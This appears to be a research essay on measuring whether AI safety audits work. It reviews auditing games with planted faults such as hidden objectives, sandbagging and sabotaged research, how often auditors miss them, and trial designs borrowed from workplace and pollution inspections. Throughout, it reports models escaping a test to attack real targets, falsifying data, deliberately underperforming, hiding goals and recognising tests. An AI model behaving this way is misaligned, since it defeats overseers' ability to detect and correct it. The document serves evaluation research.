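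Other results suggest that recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. These findings are compatible with the OpenAI and Apollo experiments, since awareness could strongly affect one model or kind of misbehaviour and barely affect another.

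Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also miss awareness it doesn't state. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model mentioned evaluations less often than its predecessor but could often tell them from real use without saying so. When OpenAI excluded the programming tasks in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes stated awareness an unlikely explanation for Astra's better results but doesn't rule out unstated awareness.

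Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in a simulated hacking challenge where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, but AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. But Claude Mythos 5 attacked real companies while wrongly believing that they were simulated, and Astra could make the same mistake.

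Evaluators have begun to discount their own good results. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra had high evaluation awareness and testing lasted three days. Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Ivanov.

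### Evidence from other developers

No other developer appears to have published a study in which it fixed forecasts in advance and scored them against its own models' behaviour after release. Outsiders could make forecasts from public conversations, but they would need the developer's private data to score them. The evidence for deployment simulation therefore comes from one company studying its own chatbot, with its own graders, over a few releases.

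Anthropic has published less systematic evidence. After its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This was a serious miss, but without a numerical forecast nobody can say how large it was. Separately, Anthropic advises caution about using automated audits to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, partly because the scenarios often contain details tailored to particular models.

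OpenAI also built tests from failures it observed when an unreleased model misbehaved during internal use. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This suggests that such tests measure something relevant, at least for failures similar to those that have already happened. It is weaker evidence that they would have predicted the first incident.

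## Measuring how often auditors miss a known fault

Anthropic's audits gave no warning of its models' break-ins, but one miss doesn't show how often such audits miss faults. Measuring that would require knowing every fault in the models, including those nobody has found. Researchers get around this by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, giving it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and counting how often the auditors find it.

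A fair trial also includes models without a planted fault, because otherwise an auditor who condemned every model would get a perfect score.

Suppose the chemistry company makes 40 copies of its chatbot and plants a fault in 20 of them. Its auditors flag 16 of the 20 faulty copies, a detection rate of 80%, and two of the 20 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. The company then asks them to examine a new chatbot, which it thinks has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and they find nothing. Out of 1,000 such chatbots, 100 would be faulty, and the auditors would pass 20 of those. They would also pass 810 of the 900 sound ones. The chance that a chatbot they pass is faulty is therefore

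20 / (20 + 810) ≈ 2.4%

Twenty faults is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 56% to 94%. Over that range, the chance of a fault after a clean audit falls from 5% to 0.7%. That chance could be higher than 5% if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones. If the auditors find only 30% of natural faults, they will pass 70 of the 100 faulty chatbots, and a clean audit will lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 8%.

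A few research groups have now run trials like this on AI systems.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

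People who have learned the answer can't play again, so Anthropic had AI agents repeat the exercise. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

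A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each of several test models and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts that only looked worrying. Researchers told a third agent which behaviour to look for, which made its job easier. The tests it built distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

To get a larger and more varied set of targets, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated every target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

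With ordinary chat alone, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internals helped with some targets, but none did as well overall.

These figures are generous in one respect, since the investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. A more capable investigator might have done better. The experiment did not measure a false alarm rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour.

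### Telling faulty models from sound ones

The UK AI Security Institute also tested whether auditors would raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four auditors five models. Two of the models deliberately underperformed on some ability tests ("sandbagging"). The other three were sound, though two of these had harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious.

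The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three sound models, and considered only the other sandbagger fit to deploy. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they classified two models correctly, catching the sandbagger they had missed and clearing one sound model, but they no longer flagged the sandbagger they had caught before.

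Taylor and colleagues call even the second result worse than chance, but someone tossing a coin for each model would do that badly half the time. They acknowledge that results from one team and a few models can't establish detection rates.

Taylor and colleagues' more useful finding may be that developers can sometimes remove sandbagging without detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof. Taylor and colleagues caution that the training may work less well on a model that sandbags to serve its own goals.

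*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on an easier problem. The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but didn't train them to hide it. An automated agent tested these and two benign models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

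The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs and missed two that weren't trying to hide. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that if Anthropic's current models were openly sabotaging the company, its audits would detect it. Their experiment supports this for an experienced auditor who reads the transcripts, but they didn't test models that hide their sabotage or behave well when they recognise a test.

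### Sabotaged research

Developers plan to have AI systems do much of their safety research, which would give a hostile system the chance to spoil the results. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert stand in for such a system. The expert carried out ten new experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached wrong conclusions.

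The 25 auditors had varying levels of experience. For each record, they had 90 minutes of working time, AI assistance, two audits already written by an AI model, and as much computing power as they wanted for rerunning experiments. They knew that, on average, half the records would be sabotaged. Across 104 audits, they gave a sabotaged record a higher probability of sabotage than an honest one 59% of the time. The 95% interval, 37% to 77%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the result is not clear evidence that they could distinguish sabotaged records from honest ones.

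Their detection rate depended on how suspicious an auditor had to be before a record counted as flagged. With a threshold of 54%, they caught 51% of the sabotaged records and flagged 31% of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised these figures to 82% and 73%. With so many false alarms, a clean audit at the lower threshold would reduce a 10% suspicion only to 6.9%. A clean audit by the auditors in the chemistry company's trial, whose detection rate was a similar 80%, would reduce it to 2.4%.

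Alarms would be nearly useless if sabotage were rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if one record in 100 were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the records flagged at a 50% threshold would be sabotaged. Investigators would have to check about 60 honest records for each sabotaged one.

Finding the exact flaw was harder. Human auditors had five guesses per record and fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws they encountered. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% without being able to run experiments, although the difference could be due to chance. One person created all the sabotage and knew the honest results beforehand, so a real AI saboteur might be easier or harder to catch.

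The next table compares the experiments. It omits intervals for experiments that audited the same targets repeatedly, because the interval calculation assumes that each result is independent.

| What auditors looked for | Auditors | Detected | 95% interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden objective | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams | 19–99% | Not measured |
| Ten planted behaviours | AI agent | 7 of 10 | 35–93% | Not reported |
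| 14 behaviours in 56 models | AI agent | 35.5–58.0% of runs | – | Not measured |
| Sandbagging, first phase | One human team | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, second phase | Same team | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 2 of 3 |
| Open sabotage | One person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 0 of 2 |
| Sabotaged research (54% threshold) | 25 people with AI help | 51% of audits | – | 31% of audits |

Only the last experiment measured both rates on more than a handful of cases, and it tested audits of research records, not of models. No published result here would let a developer reliably estimate how often an audit of a new model would detect a fault.

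### Bugs, mock weapons and blind samples

Other fields have tested their inspectors this way for decades. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting bugs in software to estimate how many natural ones remained. Suppose testers find 16 of 20 planted bugs, along with 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found about 80% of the natural bugs, and about ten remain. A later technique, mutation testing, automatically makes thousands of small changes to a program and checks whether the program's tests detect them. Engineers can write a new test for each undetected change, which improves the tests but not necessarily the finished program.

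Undercover inspectors try to carry mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners. ABC News reported in 2015 that inspectors from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017 it reported that screeners had failed around 80% of the time. That may be an improvement, but the full results are secret and the inspectors may have used different methods. Congress's General Accounting Office had warned in 2001 that screeners did considerably worse as the tests became more realistic.

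Medical laboratories often know which samples are tests. In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control published a study in which drug treatment clinics sent 13 laboratories prepared urine samples disguised as patients' samples. The laboratories missed between 11% and 94% of the samples containing barbiturates, and false alarm rates for methadone reached 66%. They had done better on samples they knew to be tests. The study showed that people, like AI models, may behave differently when they recognise a test, but it had only one round, so it couldn't show whether blind testing made the laboratories more accurate.

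### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these trials is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that make it easier to audit. But when the people planting the faults try to defeat the auditors, as they did in the sandbagging game, the faults may be harder to find than accidental ones.

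The way researchers plant a fault can affect how often auditors find it as much as the auditors' tools do. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours using four combinations of training methods. The investigator's average success rate was 51.3% with the easiest combination and 22.2% with the hardest. Nobody knows which of these rates is closer to the rate for natural faults.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", after the animals biologists use to study disease. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that many are too unlike normal models. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that followed a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models were worse at chatting than the original model, and their written reasoning looked different.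 They then retrained the original model to follow the same rules with less damage. Where general ability recovered most, one tool for reading a model's internals also improved most at revealing the rule. This is only a correlation, for one of the nine tools they ran, but it suggests that an auditing method could fail on a damaged test model and still work on an undamaged one.

They recommend checking that the behaviour appears when it should and not otherwise, that the model keeps its knowledge and can still hold a conversation, and that its reasoning and internal activity look normal. None of the 11 earlier projects they reviewed reported all of these checks.

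Sometimes the fault barely takes hold. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. An auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been right, but a careless scorer would count six misses. (In Sheshadri's own checks, all the larger models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.)

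Researchers can make these trials more convincing by varying the faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, so that a tool can't succeed by exploiting the traces of one training method. They can also have one group plant the faults and another look for them. In the sandbagging game, a referee enforced the rules between the two sides. Kane and colleagues tried their auditing method on models that another group had made, but used only the seven in which the behaviour was clear.

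But variety and independence can't show that planted faults resemble natural ones, so researchers need to try the same method on both. Kane and colleagues retrain a small, random part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour, even if it rarely shows it, should pick it up from less retraining than one that doesn't. This worked on the planted behaviours, so they tried it on Qwen3.6, a freely available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Nobody had planted this fault, which other researchers had found through a large automated search.

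Retraining 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as much of this false claiming as retraining all of them. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found in Qwen. The method also detected a natural tendency in Google's Gemma 3 to express distress in long conversations. These results are encouraging, but Kane and colleagues knew which behaviours to look for and haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

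Software engineers have compared planted bugs with real ones on a larger scale. Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real bugs in five programs. Tests that caught more of the planted bugs also tended to catch more of the real ones, but about a quarter of the real bugs had no counterpart among the common kinds of planted bug. Planted bugs were therefore a reasonable guide to how good a set of tests was, though they poorly predicted some of what it would miss.

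AI developers could start a similar collection with the faults they discover after release. For each one, they would give the original model to auditors who had never heard of the fault and count how many found it. The result would probably still understate how often auditors miss faults, because the collection can't include natural faults that nobody discovers, and those are likely to be the hardest to find.

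### When auditors agree

A company with no planted faults might instead hire two teams and compare their reports. If one reports a gap in the chatbot's filter and the other reports none, at least one team is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two teams that approved everything without looking would also agree. Suppose ten of 100 chatbots are faulty, and both teams find the same two and pass the rest. They agree about every chatbot but have missed 80% of the faulty ones.

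In Shenoy's experiment, between three and six people audited each sabotaged record, but 16 of the 33 planted flaws were missed by all of them. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw, and the fifth partly identified it. None of the five found the record's other two serious flaws. Their agreement was good evidence for the flaw they reported, but someone reading all five reports would have had no reason to suspect the other two.

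The scores also suggest that the auditors shared blind spots. With half credit for a partial identification, a single human auditor scored 21.9% on average. If every flaw had been equally hard to find and the auditors had worked independently, taking the better answer from two of them would have raised the score to about 39%. The actual figure was 33.9%, because some flaws were hard for nearly everyone. The auditors had also all started with audits written by the same AI model, which may have led them to similar conclusions.

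AI auditors can share blind spots as well. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a test in which AI models looked for known defects in BIXBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in biology. Every model missed an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", even after seeing a summary of how an AI agent had attempted the tasks. This is only one defect, but another similar model would probably have missed it too.

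Adding a different kind of auditor can help more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws in the sabotaged research that no human had identified even partly. In AuditBench, giving the investigator transcripts from Anthropic's Petri tool lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. But with those transcripts, the investigator found models' habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. A company that chose tools by average score would have dropped Petri and missed that habit more often.

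More auditors also mean more false alarms. Suppose the chemistry company hires a second team with the same 80% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, and investigates whenever either team raises an alarm. If the teams' false alarms are independent, the company will investigate 19% of sound chatbots. If their misses are independent too, the teams will together catch 96% of faults, and two clean audits will lower the estimated chance of a fault from 10% to about 0.5%. But if both teams miss the same faults, they will catch only 80%, and the estimate will fall only to about 2.7%, which is no better than after one clean audit.

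Estimating the number of undiscovered failures from two overlapping lists depends on the same assumption of independence, and the teams' reports on a new chatbot can't show whether it holds. The company could check by giving both teams the same planted faults and comparing which ones each team misses.

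## Whether audits reduce harm

Two audit teams could together catch 96% of a chatbot's faults and still make nobody safer if the company ignored their reports. To learn whether audits reduce harm, researchers have to compare the harm that follows an audit with the harm they would have seen without it.

The research on AI mostly measures steps that come before any reduction in harm. Shenoy and colleagues counted the flaws that auditors found, Williams and colleagues counted misbehaviour after release, and AISI timed how long experts needed to defeat a model's safeguards. None of them compared harm from tested systems with harm from similar untested ones. Their closest evidence is a record of repairs, such as those OpenAI made after AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards, but nobody knows what attackers would have done without the repairs.

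Researchers in other fields have made the comparison, sometimes by choosing at random whom to inspect.

### Random workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency picks some workplaces at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces picked this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages, or drove firms out of business.

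The lottery matters because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. One federal programme targets workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Some of those workplaces have simply had an unlucky year, and their injuries would probably fall the next year without an inspection, so comparing injuries before and after can make inspections look more effective than they are. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look less effective, because the inspected ones were more dangerous to begin with. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even studies that try to adjust statistically for such differences can be highly inaccurate. AI has the same problem. If developers spend the most time testing the models that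 worry them most, heavily tested models could cause more harm than lightly tested ones even if every test helped.

HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs* reports that the injury counts came from the workers' compensation system, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the inspectors' records. The 9% drop in injuries could still be too high if some employers discouraged claims after an inspection, or too low if inspections made workers more willing to file them.

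An AI regulator could hold a similar lottery among model releases. But the California study covered hundreds of separate workplaces, and injuries were common enough to count. There are only a few leading AI developers, and a person harmed by a chatbot may have no connection to the developer or its customer. Workplace inspectors also look for familiar hazards, such as a saw without a guard, and can fine an employer who leaves one in place, whereas an AI auditor may not know what hazards to look for and may have no power to make the developer remove them.

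### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. Working with the state regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories. They left 240 under the old rules and put the other 233, chosen at random, under new ones:

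1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution.
3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

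The old system was largely corrupt. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors presumably invented readings. When the colleges repeated the measurements, they found 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

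Factory auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite safeguards against it. They needed certification, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reporting. California's planned registry of AI auditors may therefore do little by itself to make audits honest.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

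Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, but many remained over the limit.

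They probably did so because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory or cutting off its electricity, for factories far above the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution because a bad report could cost the owner more than cleaning up. A similar reform would do less for AI if a bad report had no consequences for the developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that evaluators who work inside AI companies may achieve little if their work has little influence on development decisions.

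The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests the incentive made their reports more accurate, but that comparison wasn't randomized. Duflo and colleagues also measured pollution instead of illness, relying on other research that links the two.

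Developers in Illinois will hire the auditors who check them, much as factories did under Gujarat's old arrangement. Gujarat's repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A second team can sample the same factory's waste water ten days later with the same equipment, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring a model's tendency to deceive. Planted faults could partly replace repeat measurements. A regulator could include a few models with known faults and a few sound ones among those it sends to auditors, and pay the auditors according to how many of these they classify correctly.

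### Better compliance in South African hospitals

A less encouraging trial, reported by Salmon and colleagues in 2003, covered 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, ten of which entered an accreditation programme. In about two years, those ten went from meeting 38% of the programme's standards to 76%, while the other ten went from 37% to 38%. But of eight separate indicators of quality, only nurses' opinions of the care clearly improved. A Cochrane review of hospital inspections, updated in 2016, could draw no firm conclusion and found only one other study that met its criteria.

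The Illinois audits could have the same problem, because they check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer might go from keeping half of its commitments to keeping all of them while its models stayed just as dangerous. The comparison with hospitals is imperfect, since the hospitals' standards covered far more than safety, but it is still a good reason to measure harm separately from compliance.

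### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans and sold the bundles to investors. They paid credit rating agencies to assess how likely each bundle was to lose money. Scholl says in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that banks that didn't get the top rating, AAA, would go to a more compliant agency. Many bundles turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied. Investors who would have been wary of an unrated bundle may have bought one because it was rated AAA, in which case the rating did more harm than no rating would have.

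A historical case like this can't show how much of the crisis the ratings caused, as a trial might. The evidence that agencies' business interests affected their judgment is stronger. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a single agency, where the internal surveillance team rated complex loan bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first had more business at stake.

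Scholl criticises a proposal for governments to license private organisations to verify AI systems, with developers choosing which one to hire. He expects the verifiers to compete on speed and cost while doing the minimum the government requires. He points out that someone buying a building wants strict fire codes, but someone buying an AI product may prefer a lenient verifier because other people bear much of the risk.

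A lenient AI auditor could keep a good reputation for longer than a lenient credit rating agency. Investors eventually learned which AAA-rated securities had failed, so researchers could compare thousands of ratings with what happened. AI audits are harder to check because developers release far fewer leading models, and some of the failures never come to light.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers better. The Gujarat trial partly answers this objection, because its auditors could earn more by being accurate, but that incentive only works if somebody can measure accuracy.

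### Who pays, who chooses, and what evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work with AI companies often avoid taking their money. METR says it takes no payment from them apart from some free computing. In a report that NPR quotes, it acknowledged that this computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Many evaluators value access more than a fee, so a central fund like Gujarat's would remove only part of the conflict of interest. A developer could still decline to invite back a team that had embarrassed it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a law requiring outside evaluations.

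Gujarat also had more auditors to choose from. In the first year of the trial, 42 firms audited factories in two regions of one state. NPR reports that there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide, many of them specialists. A single lottery would sometimes assign a biology expert to assess computer security. The regulator could hold a separate lottery for each field, but some fields might have only two or three organisations to draw from.

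METR and Redwood Research had unusually deep access for outsiders during their pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times reports that each group sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and they had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed these weaknesses, but neither group has verified this.

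OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers couldn't independently disclose what the company had removed. They agreed to these terms for a pilot and said they expected more transparency in future.

In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each on different terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will take no payment, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce decides what goes in its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce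 will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The restriction on internal models matters because an unreleased OpenAI model has already misbehaved inside the company. If Transluce finds a serious problem in another unreleased model, that finding won't appear in the public report.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports but can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can say how redactions affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

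Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says it won't have that access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

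Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a weakness could help an attacker. But secrecy reduces what readers can learn from a clean report. Suppose an audit team finds 80% of serious faults and never raises a false alarm, and the developer keeps half of the team's findings out of the public version. Readers will hear about only 40% of serious faults. If they thought there was a 10% chance of a serious fault, a public report that mentions none should lower that to about 6%, compared with about 2% if the team could publish everything.

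### Designing a trial for AI

The chemistry company could run a trial without a regulator's help. Suppose it has ten products and worries about eight kinds of harm, which makes 80 combinations of product and harm. It gives all 80 the usual testing, then draws 40 by lottery for an extra month of red-teaming. After release, investigators who don't know which combinations got the extra month count the failures and any harm that followed.

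The main threat to this design is that the extra work affects the other combinations too. Suppose each kind of harm would normally produce 100 incidents, and extra red-teaming cuts this to 70. If the repairs also make the model more careful about other subjects, the comparison group might fall to 85. The measured reduction would then be 18% instead of the true 30%. Attackers can cause the opposite error by switching to harms in the comparison group. If 15 of the 30 incidents removed from the first group shift there, the comparison group rises to 115, and the measured reduction is 39% even though total incidents have fallen by only 7.5%. Researchers can limit the problem by keeping all the harms within one product in the same group, but if the products share a model, a repair to one may still change them all.

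A government introducing compulsory audits could instead start with a randomly chosen third of developers and add another third each year. Every developer would eventually have an audit, and until then researchers could compare those that had started with those still waiting. Illinois missed this opportunity by setting the same start date for every developer that already qualifies.

The main difficulty with a staggered start is that models, attackers and monitoring can all change a great deal in a year. Researchers must therefore compare audited and unaudited developers in the same months, and by the third year no unaudited developers are left. Developers may also fix problems while they wait, which makes the audits look less useful than they are. The trial would miss any effects that reach everyone at once, such as a new law that protects customers of audited and unaudited companies alike.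 NPR reports that a recent assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation.

A third design uses duplicate blind audits, in which two teams examine the same system without seeing each other's work. The developer could hire one team and a regulator could assign the other. If the hired teams consistently reported fewer serious faults, that would be evidence that developers were choosing lenient auditors or influencing their reports. The main threat to this design is that both teams could miss the same faults. It measures only what auditors report, so researchers would still have to find out whether better reports led to less harm.

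Legal thresholds allow a comparison without random assignment. The European Union imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Models just above and just below that threshold should otherwise be similar, so if the duties work, those just above it should cause less harm.

However, developers know the threshold, and a company that expects trouble from an audit could keep its model just below it. Models below the threshold would then differ from those above it in more than their legal duties. Few models fall close to any threshold, and crossing one triggers several duties at once. The European law requires developers above the threshold to report serious incidents as well as to test, so recorded harm above the threshold could rise even if actual harm fell.

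### How many incidents a trial needs

Suppose developers have an average of two serious incidents a year, and an audit would cut this by 30%, to 1.4. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the amount of data needed is approximately

developer-years in each group = 7.85 × (2 + 1.4) / (2 − 1.4)² ≈ 74

A developer-year is one developer observed for one year. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction if it is real. (It is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, the corresponding values from the normal distribution.)

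If the six companies that signed the White House accord formed two groups of three, the trial would take about 25 years. By then, the models and audits would no longer resemble those at the start.

The next table shows how the requirement changes with the number of incidents and the size of the effect. The last column uses the reduction that Levine and colleagues found in California.

| Serious incidents per developer a year | 50% reduction | 30% reduction | 9% reduction |
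|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 471 | 1,483 | about 18,500 |
| 2 | 24 | 74 | 925 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 93 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because AI incidents come in clusters. Several of the breaches in 2026 involved tests from the same supplier, Irregular. Developers also differ, and one with weak security may have more incidents every year. The formula assumes that the variance in the number of incidents equals the average. If it were three times the average, the 74 developer-years would become 222.

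### Counting events that come before harm

To detect a 30% reduction, researchers need about 148 incidents in the comparison group, however long those take to occur. They can reach that number sooner by counting precursors, which are more common events that sometimes lead to harm. For example, an agent getting onto the internet without permission is a precursor to an agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

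Precursors may be fairly common. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That figure is an allegation in a lawsuit, and it doesn't give a yearly rate. But if every developer had 80 such events a year, researchers using the formula would need only about two developer-years in each group. They would still need more than two developers in each group, because a difference between such small groups could simply reflect better management at one company. This is a reason to hold the lottery among products or kinds of harm, since there are many more of them than there are developers.

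Counting precursors can misstate how much a test reduces serious incidents, because some precursors are much more likely than others to lead to one. Suppose agents break a rule 200 times a year. Of these precursors, 180 are minor and have a 0.1% chance each of causing a serious incident, while the other 20 are intrusions with a 9% chance each. We would expect about two serious incidents a year, nearly all from the intrusions. If testing prevents 60 of the minor precursors and none of the intrusions, precursors fall by 30%, but expected serious incidents fall by only 3%.

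Researchers can reduce this error by counting each type of precursor separately and giving more weight to those that have led to harm before. They also need to detect precursors equally well in both groups, or an audit that improves a company's monitoring will appear to cause more precursors. Companies that know which precursor the researchers are counting may concentrate on preventing that one.

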